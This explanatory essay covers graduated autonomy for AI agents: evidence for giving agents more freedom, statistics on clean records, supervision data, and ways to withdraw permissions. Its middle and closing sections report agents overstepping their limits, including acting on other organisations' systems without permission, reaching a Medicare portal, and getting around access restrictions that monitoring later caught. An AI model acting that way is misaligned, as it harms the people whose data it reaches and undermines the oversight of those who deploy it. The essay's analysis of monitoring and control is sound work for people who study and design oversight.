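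Even when a program can measure success, someone has to check that the measurement is sound. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* describes a test in which six models worked alone to speed up the training of a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so $10,000 would have bought about 4%.

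### Half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun is among the most impressive successes. Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript, and porting means rewriting a program for a different language or system so that it still does the same things. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, described how agents had ported its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising. (Anthropic bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result.)

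That is about 48,700 lines a day. An engineer who read one line every second would need more than 13 hours a day to keep up, so reading can't have been the main safeguard. Automatic tests made the port possible. They run the program on a known input and compare the result with the correct one. The agents could rerun them after every change. If a change broke something the tests covered, a failed test showed it within minutes, and the agent could try again without waiting for a person.

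A port suits this method unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, so nobody has to decide whether a feature is a good idea. The old version also remained available if the new one failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at METR, describes a similar pattern in software generally. On certain extremely well-specified tasks, agents already seemed in early 2026 to have a time horizon of more than 100 hours, far above their horizon on METR's ordinary tasks.

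### Agents that left their assigned work

Besides failing at a task, an agent may take actions that nobody authorised. During 2026, agents from several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, acted on other organisations' computer systems without permission, in some cases during tests that their developers believed were closed off from the outside world. This can happen while an agent is making good progress on its task, so a high success rate gives no assurance against it.

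After one such incident in July, involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI modelled the test on an incident it already knew about, so the results are weak evidence of how its own model would behave in a different situation. A score of zero also does not rule out rare failures. After 300 runs without a failure, for example, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or 100 incidents in 10,000 difficult tasks.

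OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company discovered this late. For unauthorised access, the time until discovery matters as much as the error rate, because the harm grows with delay and restoring a backup can't undo it. Suppose an agent opens 20 customer records a day that it has no right to see. If an alarm stops it on the first day, the company has 20 people to inform. If someone notices after 60 days, it has 1,200, some of the logs may be gone, and the company may be unable to establish what the agent did with the information.

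### Conditions for working alone

The successes and failures differ in four respects, which can serve as conditions for unsupervised use:

1. Software can check whether the work succeeded.
2. People can undo what the assistant did.
3. Something outside the assistant limits the possible loss.
4. The cases resemble those on which someone has tested it.

| Condition | Bun port | Office shop | Unauthorised access |
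|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Tests of the program's behaviour | Profit, but not whether a promise was sensible | Often of the task, not of what else the agent did |
| Can be undone | Yes, by returning to the old version | Partly, since sold goods are gone | No |
| Loss has a limit | Yes, before release | Yes, if it can spend only its own cash | Not once the agent is outside |
| Resembles tested cases | Yes, the tests cover the same program | No, customers kept inventing requests | No |

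Meeting one condition well can partly make up for falling short on another. The office shop met only one of them well, but it was a reasonable experiment because it could lose no more than $1,000. An agent with access to health records would need a much stronger case on the other conditions, because the harm can't be undone. The third condition also has to hold when the agent misbehaves. A limit in the payment software meets this requirement, but an instruction doesn't, nor does a test environment that nobody has tried to break out of.

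Small software repairs can still need human review, even though they look ideal for unsupervised work. The project's own tests check each repair, a programmer can reverse it with one command, a bad repair does little harm before release, and developers have tested agents on thousands of similar faults. But *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that in one such benchmark human maintainers rejected half of the repairs that had passed the tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. The tests checked only that the fault was gone, so they could not catch code that the next programmer would struggle to understand.

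If nobody had reviewed those repairs, they would have been accepted. Each would have worked but made later changes a little harder. No test measures that problem, and it becomes difficult to reverse once other code depends on the repair. The first condition therefore has to be stricter than it sounds, because the check must cover every reason a competent person would have to reject the work. The same doubt applies to the Bun port, since testing whether the new program behaves like the old one can't establish that people will find half a million new lines easy to maintain.

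Watching a training run overnight may be suitable for unsupervised work even though it fails the first condition. Suppose an agent reads the measurements and wakes an engineer if something looks wrong. Software can't check whether the agent was right to stay silent, because a fault it misses looks the same as a night without faults. But the agent makes no changes itself, and without it nobody would be watching until morning. If it catches 8 faults out of 10, the engineers find the other 2 when they arrive, as they would have without the agent.

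The arrangement stops being safe if the engineers give up their morning check because the agent is on duty, since the 2 missed faults would then continue, perhaps for days. The agent would also be a poor replacement for a night shift that caught 9 out of 10 faults. Whether an assistant can work unsupervised thus depends partly on what people stop doing once it starts.

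## What evidence justifies giving an assistant more freedom?

A shop that starts by approving everything its assistant does can remove that requirement one kind of task at a time. It might let the assistant change delivery addresses without approval after a month, later let it pay refunds under £20, and always have a clerk approve damage claims. This approach, known as graduated autonomy, suits assistants that are dependable at some tasks and poor at others, because the shop can decide separately whether to trust the assistant with each task. But the shop needs a rule for when to stop requiring approval, and published proposals tend to describe the levels of freedom in more detail than the evidence that would justify moving between them.

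### Levels of freedom, and how to move between them

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role the person still plays. The refund examples in this table are illustrations.

| Level | Person's role | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the case and asks the assistant to find an order or draft a sentence |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share out the steps, and she can take over any of the assistant's |
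| 3 | Consultant | The assistant runs the case and asks for her knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant involves her only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and switch the assistant off, but nothing else |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a designer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let an agent that can only use a calculator run all day unattended.

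"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" doesn't specify what evidence should move an agent up a level. It proposes certificates in which an outside body confirms the highest level at which an agent operates. To get one, a developer has to show that the agent behaves at that level and no higher, but this doesn't establish that the level is safe. The paper also suggests testing an agent first without help from the user, then with increasing help until it reaches a chosen success rate. If that rate is 90%, an agent that fails one task in ten without help would count as level 5, the highest.

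The Digital Apprentice, Weber and Taneja's proposal to store corrections in a memory before training on them, includes a rule for giving an assistant more freedom. The assistant has a separate level for each skill, ranging from only watching, to drafting work for a person to review, to acting alone under monitoring. A skill moves up only if its latest batch of outputs needed fewer corrections than the batch three earlier, its correction rate is below a set limit, and a person authorises the change. If the company has a reliable way to score quality, enough of the outputs must also score well.

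Weber and Taneja give no figure for the limit or the batch size, so a company would know what to count but not what numbers to require. Taken literally, the requirement for fewer corrections would also hold back an assistant that had never needed any, because its correction rate couldn't fall. Their pilot measured answer quality and did not test the promotion rule.

*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse satellite images after disasters, requires different evidence at each step. The agent must first pass a benchmark that measures both whether it succeeds repeatedly and whether it holds back when it should. It then works through archived emergencies, where its results must match what analysts delivered at the time. Next it runs on live events in "shadow" mode, where nobody releases its output. After that, its work enters the normal quality checks, and the people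 in charge track how much of it the checkers reject. No agent in the field has formally passed even the first step, because no benchmark reports both measures.

The shop could copy this sequence. Shadow running is especially useful because the clerk decides each refund without seeing the assistant's answer, and a third person then settles the disagreements. It works less well for long conversations, because the customer replies to what the clerk wrote and the assistant never has to handle a reply to its own message.

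### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the assistant has handled n refunds, someone has checked them all, and none was wrong. If its true fault rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

An assistant with a fault rate of 1% would complete 300 cases in a row without a fault only about 5% of the time. A clean run of 300 cases therefore supports the claim that the fault rate is below 1%, and a clean run of 3,000 supports the claim that it is below 0.1%. This is the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean cases to estimate the highest plausible fault rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for estimating the risk of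 a complication that hasn't happened yet in more than 30 patients. For shorter runs, the exact equation is better.

The bound assumes the checker would have noticed every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical harms, recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were before accepting a report of zero events. If a checker catches a share c of faults, the bound becomes about 3/(cn). The last column shows how long the reviews would take at six minutes each.

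| Checked cases with no fault found | Upper bound, perfect checker | Upper bound, checker who catches 60% | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 43% | 1 hour |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 300 hours |

The number of tasks checked matters far more than the share. If a manager checks a random 5% of 2,000 finished tasks and all 100 are clean, the fault rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 60 faulty tasks. A team with only 200 tasks would have to check half of them to learn as much. Finding a fault raises the upper limit on the fault rate. With 300 checks, that limit is about 1% if no task is faulty and about 1.6% if one is.

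These figures are high compared with rules in use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes software that checks an agent's commands and stops asking for approval of the less dangerous kinds after ten clean approvals in a row. The paper itself argues that ten is far too few, because an agent that fails a quarter of the time could plausibly pass, although the most likely fault rate after ten clean runs is well below that. It proposes 29 clean approvals where the operator can tolerate a fault rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 149 for 2%.

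In this system a single rejection sets the count back to zero. An agent with a true fault rate of 5% would need 392 approvals on average to produce 59 clean ones in a row. The paper presents this delay as a drawback of the rule, but the rule also lets an unreliable agent pass eventually if it is allowed to keep trying. By the same formula, an agent that is wrong 10% of the time would pass after about 5,000 approvals on average, which a shop with 480 refunds a day would reach in under two weeks. The 95% figure holds for a single test whose length the company fixed in advance. If the assistant fails that test, the company should find the cause before starting another, and count the earlier failures when it decides whether to give the assistant more freedom.

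### When a clean record misleads

A long clean record can't rule out rare, severe faults. After 3,000 clean refunds, the fault rate may still be as high as 0.1%, which at 480 refunds a day would mean a wrong one about every two days. That may be acceptable if each costs £20. But if one kind of fault could send out £50,000, the shop would need about 30,000 clean cases to show that it happens less than once in 10,000. A payment limit in the software would prevent that loss from the first day. *Scan the Skill* reaches a similar conclusion and keeps 13 kinds of action restricted whatever the agent's record, including deleting a code repository and changing who has access to a system.

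An assistant's overall fault rate depends on its mix of cases. Suppose it gets 0.5% of routine refunds wrong and 10% of damage claims. If damage claims are 5% of its work, its overall fault rate is just under 1%. If they rise to 30% after Christmas, the rate becomes about 3.4%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The overall record also hides how little evidence there is about unusual cases. If only 6 of 300 clean cases were injury claims, the upper bound on the fault rate for injury claims alone is 39%. And 300 refunds for the same recalled kettle are much weaker evidence than 300 independent cases, since an assistant that gets one right will probably get them all right.

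In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that still applies. A record of 3,000 refunds handled last month stays accurate, but it can become a poor guide to the assistant's current performance if the model, prompt or tools have changed since. Feng and colleagues would void an agent's certificate for the same reason. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent's surroundings change. In Shajari's example, a trading agent that performed well in calm markets may lose its permission to trade alone when the market becomes turbulent.

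Correcting an assistant conflicts with giving it more freedom based on its record, because every correction that changes the assistant makes its earlier record less applicable. If the shop adds a rule to the memory each day, it never has 300 cases from the same system. It could instead release corrections together once a month, then run the new version on past cases before relying on the old record. Shajari suggests re-examining only the evidence that a change affects, so a friendlier greeting wouldn't require new tests of a payment limit that the software enforces. But deciding what a change affects takes judgement, and a new model may affect everything. Shajari has tested the idea only in simulated trading scenarios.

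Promoting an assistant from drafting refunds to paying them changes the risks, even if it makes the same decisions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that help run computer networks, observes that failures at low autonomy mostly waste time or mislead people, whereas failures at high autonomy cause unsafe changes and delay repairs. The review offers this as a design rule, not a measurement. The assistant's record also comes from a period when a reviewer could step in. If she steered it away from trouble early in each case, her approvals are evidence of how the two perform together, but after the promotion the assistant will work without her.

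### How users extend trust in practice

Users of coding agents seem to extend trust gradually, without any of this arithmetic. Anthropic found in its February 2026 study of Claude Code that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

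Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the earlier sections' terms, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users supervise better.

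Users don't always interrupt because they caught a mistake. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. If those shares also hold for experienced users, only about 3 of their 9 interruptions per 100 turns provided context or a correction. A fair comparison with new users would also count the actions they refuse at the approval prompt. The two trends are also separate averages, so the people who turn on automatic approval may not be the ones who interrupt.

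Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users learning where the setting is. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, and they may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

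More complex tasks don't seem to get closer supervision either. In agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That explains the pattern, but a company that set freedom by risk would usually want people more involved in complex tasks than in simple ones.

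### What the user's expertise adds

A person with 750 sessions may still know little about a given task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) therefore examined task expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

| User's apparent expertise | Agent's actions per prompt | Sessions with verified success |
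|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5 | 15% |
| Intermediate to expert | up to 12 | 28–33% |

Experts got more work out of each instruction, and their sessions succeeded more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of the novices'. This suggests that a company should decide how much freedom to give an assistant based on who is using it as well as on the task. For example, an accountant can safely give an agent a long accounting assignment that a new colleague should divide into smaller pieces.

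Experts also give the assistant different work, so the raw gap in actions per prompt between novices and experts overstates the effect of expertise. With task type, task value and several other factors held constant, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt, or about 41% more from novice to expert.

The measures are also somewhat circular. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so the same person could look less expert in a session that went badly. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation, but none of these would reveal a fault that both the tests and the user missed. The study is good evidence that knowledge helps people direct an agent, but it doesn't measure how many of the agent's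 errors they catch.

### A better assistant or a less attentive reviewer?

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A fall like that doesn't prove that the assistant needs less supervision, because the number of corrections depends on both how many faults the assistant makes and how many of them people notice. Corrections could fall by half because the assistant makes fewer faults or because people miss more of them.

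| | Faults in 100 cases | Corrected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Later, with a better assistant | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Later, with a less attentive reviewer | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The correction rate is the same in the last two rows, but missed faults have halved in one and nearly doubled in the other. To tell them apart, the manager needs someone else to check a random sample of finished cases against the original records, without seeing the reviewer's verdict. In 200 cases, a good checker would find about 4 faults if the assistant has improved and about 14 if the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Planted errors, which Weber and Taneja also recommend, measure the reviewer's attention directly.

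Anthropic has some evidence for the more favourable explanation. Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell. But Claude judged whether those sessions succeeded, and a session can look successful in the transcript when the code has a fault nobody noticed. Independently checking the finished code would provide stronger evidence.

Users may also intervene less because the product has changed. In one mode of Cursor's code editor, an automatic reviewer examines risky actions and sends its objections to the agent, which can often find another way without asking the user. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. If interruptions drop after a company switches to such a mode, the drop is not evidence about its staff's attention or the model's reliability.

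### Taking freedom back

An assistant's freedom should be easier to remove than to extend. If the shop resumes reviewing a good assistant unnecessarily, it loses some staff time, but if it leaves a bad one unreviewed, wrong payments continue. In Weber and Taneja's design, a skill can move up only with a person's authorisation, but it moves down automatically if the correction rate passes a limit or the requests become too unfamiliar.

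After promotion, though, the correction rate is less likely to reveal a problem because nobody reviews every output any more, so the shop has to keep checking a random sample. It might return a task to full review if it finds two or more faults in 50 checked cases. If the true fault rate has stayed at 1%, this rule would trigger by chance about 9% of the time. If a model update has raised the rate to 5%, it would trigger about 72% of the time. A larger sample would allow a rule with fewer false alarms and fewer missed increases. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, adds a check that doesn't require new cases. It reruns a set of earlier tasks and automatically demotes the agent if, for example, a model upgrade makes the results worse.

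OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, then paused that access. Under monitoring, the model had behaved in ways that tests before deployment had missed, including getting around restrictions on its access to outside systems. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions during long runs, and gave users a better view of what it was doing.

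OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because steps that each look harmless can lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

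The early failures did limited damage to the company's plans because few people had access and someone was watching. The case for restoring access is harder to judge. Replaying known failures can't reveal new kinds, and the trouble began with a new kind. OpenAI also doesn't say how many sessions the several weeks included. With no serious failure in 300 sessions, the true rate could still be 1%, while none in 30,000 would put it below 0.01%. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused other work in August over cybersecurity risks and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, which is also graduated autonomy but starts from a lower level.

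Withdrawing a permission also has to affect work already under way. If the shop lowers its limit for automatic refunds from £200 to £50 at noon, a £180 refund that the assistant approved at 11:55 may still be waiting in a queue. Shajari's design gives each authorisation a version number, which the software checks at payment, so the old approval fails and the refund goes to a clerk.

A shop can return refunds to full human review only if it has clerks available to do it. At six minutes each, reviewing 480 refunds a day takes 48 hours of work, or six people. A shop that has moved those people to other jobs can't resume full review overnight, so before it gives the assistant more freedom with a task, it should plan how it would take the task back. It might keep two trained reviewers for the largest payments and let the rest wait.
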